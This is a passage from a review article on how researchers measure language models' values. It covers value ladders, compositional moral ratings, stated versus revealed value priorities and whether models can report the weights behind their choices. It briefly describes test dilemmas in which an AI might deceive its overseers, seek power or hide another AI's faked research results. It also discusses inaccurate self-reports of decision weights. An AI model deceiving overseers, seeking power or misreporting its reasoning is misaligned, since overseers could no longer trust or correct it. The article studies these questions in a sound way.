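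Seror also fitted an ideal answer to each statement for each of the seven models, and all of them fell between 2.2 and 3.1. He interprets this as a neutral moral stance, but a model that chose at random would probably look neutral too, because most of the packages contained middling answers. Llama 3.2 1B strongly disagreed with all five statements when it could answer freely, yet its fitted ideals were between 2.2 and 2.8.

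This is weak evidence for a moral scale, and the models are now two years old. Most of Guzmán and colleagues' participants never broke a similar rule. The contrast is striking but hard to interpret, because those participants faced a single dilemma with a much simpler trade-off.

### Does more of a good thing ever count against an option?

A ranking of a fixed list of outcomes may not extend to new ones. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this with outcomes from the list on which Mazeika and colleagues had reported coherent preferences. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome to make a seven-step "value ladder".

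Suppose the original outcome is that a town gets a decent clinic. The lower steps describe a poorly equipped clinic and the higher steps an excellent one. A model that prefers the decent clinic to a new library should also prefer the excellent clinic to the library. If it picks the library instead, its choices form a circle, because it prefers the excellent clinic to the decent one, the decent one to the library, and the library to the excellent clinic.

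The final test used 100 ladders. Many were not narrowly about morality, including 29 about US politics, 15 about personal finances and 11 about human wellbeing. Ajayi and colleagues compared every step of each ladder with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times each, with half the trials in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with an outside statement gives a curve of seven win rates, one for each step. The curve is strictly monotonic if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. Win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% pass, but if the fifth is 48% instead of 65%, the curve fails.

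An average of 59.5% of curves passed across 16 model configurations. The table covers the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning, and also shows how many curves had a statistically significant upward trend.

| Model | Strictly monotonic, reasoning off | Strictly monotonic, reasoning on | Upward trend, reasoning off | Upward trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
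| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

With reasoning on, five of the six models passed the strict monotonicity test more often, but upward trends became rarer in all six. This is probably because a flat curve also passes the test. If a model picks the library over every version of the clinic, the clinic's win rate is 0% at all seven steps, so it never falls. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate with reasoning on, and its average curves were notably flat. Reasoning may therefore have made choices between clinics and libraries more one-sided without making them more sensitive to improvements in the clinic.

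A flat curve can be correct, since a cure for cancer should beat a kayak however good the kayak is. But it also means the rise from 41.3% to 58.6% in GPT-5.4 may not come from finer distinctions in value. Ajayi and colleagues also capped GPT-5.4's output at 200 tokens with reasoning on, compared with 3,000 for Opus 4.6, so the result may not hold for reasoning at full length.

Noise can also make a coherent model fail the strict test. If the real chance of choosing the clinic rises from 45% to 55% between two steps, the measured rate will still fall about one time in five with 20 independent tries at each step, and every curve has six places where this could happen. The actual noise was probably lower, because Ajayi and colleagues used the setting that makes a model's answers vary least.

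The paper's other measures suggest that most falls were small. On average, the closest curve that only rises or only falls accounted for 93% of the variation in win rates. For 95% of model and ladder combinations, position on the ladder also helped to predict choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting. The models' choices broadly followed the ladders, and the falls would matter mainly when the clinic and the library were close in value.

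Some dips may come from the ladders themselves. Ajayi and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check 146 candidate ladders, and they kept those that it ordered correctly and that showed no strong sign of a hidden second difference between steps. Only nine of the 146 clearly passed the check for hidden differences, and 115 were inconclusive. They didn't exclude ladders for an inconclusive result, so a higher step in some ladders may have changed more than the intended quality.

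The order of the steps is less doubtful. When the tested models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the higher one 97% of the time. If a model then picks the higher step over an outside statement less often than it picks the lower step over the same statement, it contradicts its own direct comparison, regardless of how GPT-5.5 judged the ladder. But two neighbouring steps can be in the right order and still be almost equally good, so a dip between them is weak evidence of inconsistency.

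In the GPT-5.4 family, the mini version was more coherent than the full one, with reasoning on or off. This conflicts with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that coherence grows with size. Ajayi and colleagues also report that coherence was weakest for religion and personal freedom, though the evidence is limited to one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom. They suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data.

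### Do the scores of single acts add up?

In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's ratings of single acts predict its judgment of someone who has done two of those acts. They used ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at their default reasoning settings.

The models repeatedly chose which of two people was morally better. In one round, each person had done one act from a list of 229. In another, each had done two acts. Zhang and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to the choices, using a system from chess in which the winner takes points from the loser and gains more for beating a stronger opponent. The models did not write these ratings themselves.

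If a model rates a person by adding up their acts, the sum of the two single-act ratings should predict the person's rating. The sum predicted it fairly well, explaining 73% of the variation on average, from 56% for MiniMax M2.5 to 80% for Qwen3.5 Flash. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, the sum would predict well if the model used nearly any rule that counts both acts. A model could give one act twice the weight of the other and still rate a person with two heroic acts far above a person with two cruel ones.

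A sharper test compares people whose acts have about the same total score but differ in how extreme they are. Some people had one extreme virtue and one minor wrong. For example, one person pulled a stranger and a baby from a burning car, but also drank during work hours without the boss knowing. Others had two minor virtues, such as enforcing a rule and giving a homeless person a spare sandwich. The two groups' average totals were almost equal (2,119 and 2,120), but when the models rated each person as a whole, they scored those with an extreme virtue 35 points higher. All ten models showed this extremity premium.

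By the Elo formula, a lead of 35 points gives a 55% chance of winning a comparison. That probably understates the preference, because everyone started with the same rating and had only 15 comparisons to move away from it. Zhang and colleagues found a lead of between 35 and 43 points in all their checks, which included matching people more closely on their totals and replacing the labels "minor" and "extreme" with human ones.

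The premium would also appear if the models simply add but Elo ratings understate how far extreme acts are from ordinary ones, so it doesn't prove that the models use another rule. Suppose the ratings put a rescue two points above neutral, a minor virtue one point above and a minor wrong one point below, but the model values the rescue at four. Adding the ratings puts two minor virtues ahead of a rescue plus a minor wrong by 2 to 1, while a model that adds its own values will prefer the rescuer by 3 to 2. Zhang and colleagues allowed for a curved relationship between the total and the judgment of the person, but not for the possibility that equal gaps between single-act ratings reflect unequal gaps in value. Under either explanation, adding up the single-act ratings will undervalue the rescuer.

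Because each person has two acts, the study also can't distinguish adding the acts' scores from averaging them. If a hero also returns a lost wallet, adding raises the hero's score slightly, but averaging lowers it because the second act is less impressive than the first.

The results also depend on only 20 acts, which Zhang and colleagues combined to make all 160 two-act descriptions. Their margins of error don't account for how the results might differ with other acts. Some of the 20 are odd examples of their category. The "minor" virtues include volunteering to treat highly contagious patients during a deadly epidemic and reading posts that pay tribute to veterans.

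Zhang and colleagues gave 25 people ten of the comparisons. When one person's acts had a much higher total, the participants agreed with the models 91% of the time. When the totals were nearly equal and only one person had an extreme virtue, agreement fell to 62%, which was not reliably different from an even split. In each of these close cases, all ten models favoured the same person.

The study compared individual human votes with model ratings built from many choices, so it doesn't show that models are more uniform than people. A model that picked the rescuer 55% of the time would still rank the rescuer first, and its rating would not show that it chose differently 45% of the time.

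Zhang and colleagues also calculated exploratory exchange rates between the principles, and these rates can't all fit one scale. Over ten models, one step of sanctity on their scale from extreme wrong to extreme virtue was worth 1.92 steps of care, and one step of care was worth 0.55 steps of authority. One step of sanctity should therefore be worth about 1.06 steps of authority, slightly more than one, but the direct comparison gave only 0.69. Each principle had only four acts, so the mismatch may reflect those acts more than the models' values.

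## Do stated value priorities match choices in moral dilemmas?

Fitting a scale to a model's choices takes hundreds of questions. Asking the model which values matter most, then using the answer to predict its choices, takes far fewer. A model's stated priorities are the ranking it gives when asked about values in the abstract, and its revealed priorities are the ranking researchers infer from its choices in concrete cases. A model that ranks honesty above kindness should usually pick the honest option when the two conflict. The cases are nearly always hypothetical, so even revealed priorities are based on the model's answers rather than its actions.

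### How researchers compare the two rankings

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the LitmusValues test in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, and several later studies reuse it. They drew 16 values, including truthfulness, care, privacy and creativity, from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. They measured stated priorities by asking models which of two values was more important. They asked about every pair in both orders and with five wordings, which made 1,200 questions in total.

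The revealed priorities come from AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 dilemmas that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has been faking its results in medical research, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also tagged each action with the values that support it. When a model chooses an action, each value behind it gets a win and each value behind the rejected action gets a loss. Chiu and colleagues turned the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the chess rating system that Zhang and colleagues used for single acts, and ranked the values by rating.

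The last step is to calculate the rank correlation between the two lists, which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. For 16 values without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / 4,080

Here *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks. The formula squares each difference, so one large difference has a big effect. A value that goes from 14th to first has a *d* of 13, which alone lowers the correlation by 0.25.

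### A correlation near zero

The correlation between stated value priorities and choices in dilemmas was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when the models had to answer without explanation. Adding a definition of each value to the questions hardly changed the results (−0.118 and −0.279). Both models ranked privacy 14th in the abstract and first in the dilemmas, which alone lowers each correlation by 0.25.

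The evidence suggests that stated priorities were a poor guide to these choices, but the negative correlations don't show that the models chose the opposite of what they had endorsed. Two unrelated rankings of 16 values would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as Claude's nearly a quarter of the time. GPT-4o's result is also compatible with a positive correlation of up to about 0.4.

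Chiu and colleagues also found that revealed priorities were more consistent than stated ones. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, Claude's revealed rankings scored 0.762 across five contexts, such as healthcare and education, while its stated rankings scored 0.550 across the five wordings. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.692 and 0.629. Raising the reasoning effort of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 made little difference to their revealed priorities.

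The comparison is uneven, because changing the wording of a question and changing the setting of a dilemma are different tests. Still, random inconsistency alone can't explain a correlation near zero. If the two rankings had the same underlying order, and each varied only as much as these figures suggest, pooling the wordings and settings should still give a correlation of about 0.9.

### What the tags can get wrong

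A systematic error in the tags could explain it. Two people checked the tags by rating how strongly the tagged values supported the actions in 150 of the dilemmas. Their average rating was 4.25 out of 5, so most tags were reasonable. But a value can support an action without being the reason a model chose it.

Suppose a model decides every case by honesty alone, and professionalism happens to support the honest action in 80% of the dilemmas that involve both. The model will then choose the action that professionalism supports in 80% of those dilemmas, even though professionalism never affects its choice. The same value can also support both actions. In a dilemma about whether to play down the risks of another AI system that provides healthcare, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tagged one action with care and protection, and the other with protection, professionalism and truthfulness. A model's choice between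 them doesn't show how much it values protection.

A larger problem is that most of the dilemmas ask whether an AI system should do something risky, such as deceive its overseers or gain power. If a model generally refuses such acts, its choices will count as wins for whatever values Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed in favour of refusing. Among the actions that models chose, those tagged with creativity were 2.89 times as likely to count as power-seeking as those without that tag. For truthfulness, the figure was 0.22. Creativity may rank near the bottom because it often accompanies acts that models avoid, and privacy may rank first because privacy violations were a common risk in the dilemmas.

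The same habit could explain the best evidence that revealed priorities reflect what models value. Across 28 models, those with higher ratings for privacy tended to behave more safely on HarmBench, a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests (a correlation of 0.51), while those with higher ratings for care tended to behave less safely (−0.48). The ratings therefore help predict how models behave elsewhere, but a general tendency to refuse would produce this pattern whether or not the models place a high value on privacy.

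The format adds a further bias because the first action always meant doing what the dilemma proposed and the second meant not doing it. A model that tended to pick the second answer because of its position would seem to prefer the values behind refusing.

Ranking also exaggerates small differences. In a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, only 28 Elo points separated the fifth value, protection, from the ninth, professionalism. By the Elo formula, that gap gives protection a 54% chance of beating professionalism. Changing a few tags could reorder the middle of the list.

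### Cases written to test one principle

Researchers can avoid tagging by writing each case to test a particular principle. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) uses 23 general questions, with several concrete cases for each. It compares how often a model favoured a principle in ten paraphrases of the general question with how often it favoured the same principle in the cases. The two shares differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Many of the questions concerned investment, trust or dating. For the four on moral dilemmas, the differences were 24 points for GPT-4.1 and 42 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

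Some of these gaps aren't contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it chose to swerve a car into one pedestrian to spare five. It chose not to swerve when doing so would hit two people instead of one, which Gu and colleagues count as a deviation. But agreeing to sacrifice one life doesn't commit the model to sacrificing two. Another general question was whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. The answer is a belief about other people's preferences, so it can differ from the model's own preference without contradiction.

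Gu and colleagues left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, even though they asked it to pick one of two answers. It did choose in the concrete cases. Unless researchers force a model like this to state its priorities, they have few stated priorities to compare with its choices.

### What happens when models can answer "equal" or "depends"

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) tested how much of the LitmusValues result came from forcing models to choose. It tested 24 models on the same 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas. In some versions, the models could also answer that two values were equal or that the choice depended on the situation.

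The models chose these neutral options in 48.2% to 100% of their answers to the abstract questions, depending on the model. Mahajan and colleagues excluded the neutral answers and ranked the values by the share of the remaining comparisons each one won. The table shows how the correlation with revealed priorities changed.

| Neutral answers to abstract questions | Neutral answers to dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
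|---|---|---|
| Not allowed | Not allowed | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Allowed | Not allowed | Markedly higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Allowed | Allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The rise in the second row may occur because forced answers are often arbitrary but count as much as clear preferences. Dropping the neutral answers leaves only the comparisons with a clear preference, and those match the model's choices better. More capable models also had higher correlations in this version (0.58 across 16 models), a pattern that was absent when every answer was forced.

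But leaving out neutral answers limits the correlation to cases where a model states a priority, so it doesn't show whether a model's priorities predict its choices in general. If a model answers "it depends" when asked whether honesty outweighs kindness, its answer gives no prediction to test. Even the model that gave the fewest neutral answers did so nearly half the time.

The exclusions can also distort the ranking, because each value is then compared with a different set of values. Suppose a model's priorities, from highest to lowest, are truthfulness, justice, learning and creativity. It picks truthfulness over justice and learning over creativity, and answers "depends" to every other pair. Justice has lost its only counted comparison and learning has won its only one, so learning ranks above justice despite being a lower priority.

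The problem gets worse as neutral answers increase. A model that is neutral 95% of the time gives only 60 non-neutral answers out of 1,200, or seven or eight for each value. Mahajan and colleagues excluded only models that were neutral more than 99% of the time. The new questions also all asked which value should have priority when the two conflict. The originals seem to have been worded differently, so some of the improvement may come from clearer questions.

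When models could also answer the dilemmas neutrally, Ministral models with 8 billion parameters did so almost every time, while Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 still picked an action in most cases. Neutral answers often left too few choices to rank 16 values, and the remaining choices were probably the easiest cases, so the fall in the correlation doesn't show that the models' choices contradicted their stated priorities. "Depends" is also a less useful answer to a dilemma than to an abstract question, because the dilemma already describes the situation and somebody has to act.

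Mahajan and colleagues then tried to make each model's choices match its stated ranking by putting the ranking into its instructions. They told the model to find the highest-ranked value behind each action and choose the action whose value ranked higher. A few small models, such as Gemma 3 4B, became slightly more consistent, but many models became less so, including every Claude model tested. Mahajan and colleagues compare this with earlier work in which similar instructions improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six.

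This failure is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. The instructions didn't include Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tags, so a model had to infer which values each action served. A model that followed the instructions but interpreted a dilemma differently would be counted as not following them. Even with the same tags, the rule doesn't determine a choice when the same top value supports both actions. It also considers only the highest-ranked value in each dilemma, so how often a model chose actions supported by a low-ranked value would depend mostly on which other values appeared with it.

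### Asking about the same case in different ways

Comparing abstract values with choices in dilemmas changes both the subject of the question and the form of the answer. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) kept the subject fixed. It tested 35 configurations of open-weight models on 5,144 situations from four collections, including AIRiskDilemmas. A model rated each response to a situation separately, using one of six phrases. In other requests, it chose between the responses, shown in both orders, and wrote a short answer.

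Models' ratings of responses did predict their choices. In the median configuration, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. All 17 configurations with enough usable answers scored above chance in all four collections, and ten met every statistical requirement. This calculation doesn't use tags, so it is better evidence of consistency than any correlation between lists of values.

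The agreement weakened when Chetvergov and colleagues inferred values from the answers. They built a profile of ten values, such as security and benevolence, for each kind of response. In the median configuration, the profiles from ratings and choices had a rank correlation of 0.73. The free-text profile had a correlation of 0.43 with the ratings profile and 0.50 with the choices profile. These profiles depend on software that detects values in text, and it couldn't score enough of the answers in all four collections to meet the researchers' own standard.

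Different detectors also gave different results. Two of them matched a third detector's leading value in less than a third of the free answers. Three human annotators who labelled 200 answers agreed only moderately (0.415 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A low correlation between value profiles may therefore result more from unreliable labels than from the model itself.

When Chetvergov and colleagues bypassed the labels, the models' written answers looked much more consistent with their choices. Each model chose between its own earlier answer and the prepared responses. The median preference for its own answer was 0.79 on a scale from −1 to +1, and every configuration that met the requirements showed this preference. This doesn't prove that the models have stable values, because a model might simply favour its own style of writing. The order of the options also affected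 choices in all 18 configurations with enough data to test this, which is a reason to doubt any revealed ranking based on a single order.

Answer length also seems to matter. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short choices in 1,360 everyday dilemmas with answers containing 5, 10 or 20 arguments. They tested five small model families from 2024, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They told the models to put arguments for their most preferred values first, and measured each value's priority by its average place in the order.

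The priorities from long answers correlated only weakly with those from short choices. Priorities from answers with five arguments also differed from those with 10 or 20, which agreed better with each other. Training the models to follow instructions and human preferences modestly raised the consistency between short and long answers.

LitmusValues counts a full win for every value behind a choice. Nair and Wang handled this better by using a method designed to rate individual players in team games, which spreads the credit over all those values. But they sorted arguments into 301 values, many of which overlap. In one example, GPT-4o tagged a single argument with respect for personal space, personal autonomy, respect for boundaries and respect for property. Slightly different wording could change the tags without changing the model's view, which would lower the correlations.

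Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) also found a weak match between models' stated values and their advice, even though they asked about values for each specific case. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, they described a user's problem and asked the model whether its advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of ten values. The model then wrote the advice, either directly or after four steps of written reasoning, and GPT-4.1 models labelled the values in it. The score in the table is 1 for a perfect match and gives rare labels as much weight as common ones.

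| Model | Direct advice | Advice after written reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

All four models did slightly better than chance, and written reasoning helped only Gemini. But the scores overstate the mismatch for most values. By the researchers' measure of distance, GPT-4o's direct advice matched at least six or seven of the ten stated values on average. Advice that didn't mention a value also counted as neutral towards it, so a model that endorsed five values and discussed two would score lower for being brief. Rakshit and colleagues found an agreement of 0.62 between their automatic labels and people's, compared with 0.81 between two people.

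### From a judgment of responsibility to a decision

A judgment can fail to predict a choice because the two involve different moral questions. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models cases in which two patients need the same kidney. Patient B had done something that may have contributed to the illness, such as drinking heavily or smoking, and Patient A had not. Seven of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 configurations. The researchers compared the models' answers with those from an earlier study of people.

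When asked whether Patient B was responsible for the harmful behaviour, models and people gave nearly the same average rating, 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But when asked who should get the kidney in a related set of cases, 67.6% of people chose Patient A, while model configurations chose Patient A 9.4% of the time with reasoning on and 24.7% with reasoning off. Otherwise, the models mostly chose the third option, which was to leave the decision to chance.

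Someone who knew only the responsibility ratings and assumed that models act on them as people do would have predicted most of these decisions wrongly. But the models also rated the unfairness of deciding on the basis of Patient B's behaviour at 5.6 out of 7, while people averaged 3.9. Their written reasoning usually acknowledged Patient B's responsibility, then set it aside in favour of equal treatment. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the models are internally consistent but follow a different principle from most people.

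The preference for chance also mostly held when the researchers asked about the kidney without the other questions and when they replaced "decide randomly" with phrases such as "flip a coin". Exceptions included Llama 4 Scout, which nearly always chose Patient A, and GPT-5.4 mini, which chose Patient B about 20% of the time. Facts about responsibility also influenced the choices somewhat. With reasoning off, models gave Patient A the kidney in 37.4% of cases when Patient B had known the risks, but in only 12.6% when Patient B had no access to that information.

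A responsibility rating measures how responsible a patient is. The allocation also depends on how heavily responsibility should weigh relative to equal treatment, which the rating doesn't measure. A mismatch between a model's stated values and its choices is a contradiction only if the stated values imply a particular choice. For example, a model can rate honesty as very important and still soften a painful truth if it thinks little honesty is at stake.

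### Why the rankings disagree

Chiu and colleagues favour the explanation that models misstate their priorities, perhaps because they give the answers that seem desirable. On this view, a model has fairly stable priorities, and dilemmas reveal them better than asking the model does. Revealed rankings are consistent across contexts, which supports this view, but they would also agree if the tags had the same bias in every context. Stable priorities should also show up when a model writes a long answer, but Nair and Wang found little sign of them there, at least in small models.

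Another possibility is that abstract rankings of values have no definite meaning. Whether privacy matters more than care depends on how private the information is and how badly someone needs help. A person could reasonably refuse to rank them, and many models do so when they can. This would explain why Llama 3.1 405B's correlation rose so much once it could decline, and why ratings of specific responses predict choices better than lists of values do. Rakshit and colleagues still found some mismatch in concrete cases, although errors in their labels could account for much of it.

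The dilemmas may also fail to isolate the values in their tags. This is the most convincing explanation for privacy's jump from 14th place to first. But bad tags can't be the whole explanation. Mahajan and colleagues used the same tags and found a correlation of about 0.7, which no change to the abstract questions could have produced if the tags were mostly noise.

The evidence best supports a combination of vague abstract questions and imperfect tags, with less support for hidden priorities that models misreport. None of these studies asked models to explain the weights behind their own choices, as *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) does, so they can't show whether models misreport those weights. A better test would change one value at a time. For example, researchers could vary only how sensitive the private information in a dilemma is and see when the model's choice changes.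 If the model protects even trivial information when doing so causes serious harm, it gives privacy a high priority. If its choice never changes with the information's sensitivity, privacy was only a tag on an action that the model chose for another reason.

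## Can a model report the weights behind its own choices?

A general question about honesty and kindness doesn't specify which cases it covers. Researchers can instead ask a model how much each feature of two particular options counted in its choice between them. To check the answer, they need to know the actual weights, which they can estimate if they design the options themselves rather than label their features afterwards. The best tests of this kind use medicines, software and consumer goods, not moral dilemmas.

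### Recovering weights from choices

Researchers describe two options by the same few attributes, vary the attributes over hundreds of pairs and record the model's picks. They then fit a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best reproduce those picks. Freedman and Toni, in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, code each attribute as −1 for low, 0 for medium and 1 for high, and use the formula

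P(A) = σ(*b* + Σ*wd*)

Here *d* is option A's value on an attribute minus option B's, *w* is that attribute's weight, and *b* is any general preference for whichever option is labelled A. As in Huang's formula, σ converts the total into a probability. An attribute's contribution to a particular choice is *w* × *d*.

The table shows an invented choice between two drugs, with *b* set to 0.

| Attribute | Weight | Option A | Option B | Difference | Contribution |
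|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.0 | Medium | Low | +1 | +1.0 |
| Safety | 0.8 | High | Low | +2 | +1.6 |
| Durability | 0.5 | Low | High | −2 | −1.0 |
| Adherence | 0.4 | Medium | High | −1 | −0.4 |

The contributions add up to 1.2, so the model should pick option A about 77% of the time. Safety contributes the most, even though efficacy has a larger weight, because the drugs differ more in safety. The attribute with the largest weight can therefore differ from the one that contributes most to a particular choice.

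Because the attributes vary separately, the effect of one can't easily be mistaken for the effect of another, as could happen with the values in Chiu and colleagues' tagged dilemmas. The fitted weights can also be quite stable. *JudgeProfile* (2026) applies the same method to models that judge texts by comparing them. Its estimates of how reliably the method recovers a single judge's weights ranged from 0.911 to 0.986, where 1 is perfect. The weights of different judges were less alike, with an average correlation of 0.609.

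### Naming the attribute that mattered most

Freedman and Toni tested four models with thinking on and off. For the two GPT models, "on" meant low reasoning effort and "off" meant minimal. For Ministral, they used two separately trained versions. The models chose between drugs, public policies or pieces of software, each described by four attributes.

The model gave its choice and the most important attribute for that choice in a single line, such as "A. Safety." In a fresh conversation, it scored each attribute from 0 to 1 for how decisive the options' difference on that attribute was. These scores are the study's closest equivalent to stated importance weights.

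Freedman and Toni fitted weights to 400 problems for each subject and tested them on 100 others. The weights predicted 80.4% of the held-out choices, compared with 69.2% for a rule that counts every attribute equally. The researchers then identified the "driver" of each choice, the attribute that contributed most to the option the fitted weights predicted. The driver matched the attribute the model named 61.0% of the time and the attribute with the highest decisiveness score 61.3% of the time.

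The table averages the results over the three subjects.

| Model | Thinking | Choices predicted | Named attribute matched driver | Top-scored attribute matched driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Off | 87% | 70% | 74% |
| GPT-5-mini | On | 86% | 78% | 72% |
| GPT-5-nano | Off | 83% | 48% | 42% |
| GPT-5-nano | On | 80% | 64% | 64% |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 83% | 60% | 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | On | 82% | 69% | 68% |
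| Ministral-3-14B | Off | 77% | 56% | 63% |
| Ministral-3-14B | On | 65% | 44% | 63% |

With thinking, the GPT and Qwen models named the attribute behind their choices more accurately in all three subjects. Ministral's thinking version did worse, but the fitted weights also predicted its choices poorly, so it is less certain what drove them.

The decisiveness scores were more repeatable than the named attributes but no more accurate. When Freedman and Toni compared answers to different versions of the same problem, the top-scored attribute matched in 68.7% of comparisons and the named attribute matched in 62.4%.

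Some models also gave positive scores to attributes that could not have affected the choice because the two options were identical on them. With thinking off, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B did this about 88% of the time. With thinking on, they almost always gave these attributes a zero. Without thinking, their scores seem to reflect both the general importance of an attribute such as safety and its role in the particular choice.

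### How much of the disagreement is real?

Naming one of the four attributes at random would match the driver 25% of the time, but this baseline is too low because the driver always favours the predicted option, and often only one or two attributes do. If all three levels were equally common in the problems, picking at random from the attributes that favour the predicted option would match a little over 60% of the time. But the model chooses the other option in about a fifth of cases, so naming a random attribute that favours the option it chose would match about half the time. The actual figure, 61.0%, is not much higher.

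Errors in the fitted weights also limit how high the score can go. Suppose the weights predict option A because of its safety, but the model picks option B for its durability and reports this correctly. The study counts that report as a mismatch. A model that always named an attribute favouring its own choice could score at most 80.4%, so 61.0% is only about a third of the way from the score for careless naming to the highest possible score.

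Near ties account for more of the disagreement. In one analysis, Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the option the model chose, which removes the problem of wrong predictions. The named attribute differed from the driver in 42.0% of cases where the top two contributions were closest, but in 11.0% where they were furthest apart. The second group is easier partly because it includes more cases in which only one attribute favours the chosen option.

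Wrong predictions and near ties don't explain every failure to name the driver. With thinking off, GPT-5-nano named it in only 36.8% of software choices, although the fitted weights predicted 86.5% of those choices. Naming any attribute that favoured the chosen option would probably have been right more often. In a separate test on hospital cybersecurity plans with six attributes, Freedman and Toni again defined the driver by the actual choice. GPT-5-mini named it 64.4% of the time and Qwen3-14B 56.0%, both with thinking off.

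Two checks show that the fitted weights reflect real patterns in the models' choices. In the first, Freedman and Toni replaced the drugs' durability with an irrelevant control attribute, the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named this attribute as the most important in 0.2% to 0.3% of answers, and it was the fitted driver in 1.1% to 1.6%, so neither the choices nor the reports were arbitrary. But anyone could guess that a label's border doesn't affect patients, so this check doesn't show that the models know how they choose.

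The second check is an occlusion test, in which researchers hide a piece of information and see whether the choice changes. Freedman and Toni either deleted an attribute from both descriptions or set it to medium in both. They tested GPT-5-mini on drugs, Qwen3-14B on policies and Ministral-3-14B on software, all with thinking off. Attributes with larger fitted weights generally had more effect on the choices.

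The most informative cases are the 314 in which the model named an attribute other than the driver of its actual choice.

| Change to both options | Choice changed when applied to the driver | Choice changed when applied to the named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the attribute | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Set the attribute to medium | 59.6% | 30.6% |

When the fitted weights and the model's own report disagreed, the weights usually showed more accurately what affected the choice. Some choices would have changed anyway, because the models' answers vary from one try to the next, but this applies to both columns. The attribute the model named often mattered too, so many of these reports were probably incomplete rather than false.

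### Asking for weights that researchers chose

A model might name safety because people generally care about safety in medicines, not because it has any information about its own choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ruled out this kind of guess by training models to follow random weights.

Plunkett and colleagues invented choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a condo. Each character had five weights between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. They then used regression on new choices to measure the weights the models had learned.

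In separate conversations, the models saw similar pairs of options and reported only the weights they would use. No choices appeared in these conversations, so the models couldn't work out the weights from their own choices. They also had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. The table gives the correlations between the reported weights and the learned weights.

| Weights compared with the learned weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
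|---|---|---|
| Random weights used to create the training choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reports from the original model, before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the learned weights, so general knowledge can't explain the correlations of 0.54 and 0.50. The last row comes from a second round of training, in which the models saw accurate reports for half the characters and then reported weights for the other half. Plunkett and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.80 as the highest that researchers have found for people on comparable tasks.

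The second round of training also helped with new characters, for whom the models had learned no special weights. The correlation between their reports and their choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is promising because the models couldn't have memorised those weights. But some of the improvement may come from learning to use the scale. The models had to report "how heavily" they weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, and the question didn't explain that a negative number meant wanting less of it.

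A correlation of 0.54 still leaves many errors. If reports and learned weights both follow bell curves, a model's report will put two attributes in the right order about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.75, that rises to about 77%.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. But they note, as Plunkett and colleagues do, that the reports may not come from observing a decision as it happens. Training on Macbeth's choices could also have taught the model a separate fact about his taste in ceilings, which it then repeats. That would be good enough for someone who only needs the right number, but the report would become wrong if later training changed the model's choices without updating the fact.

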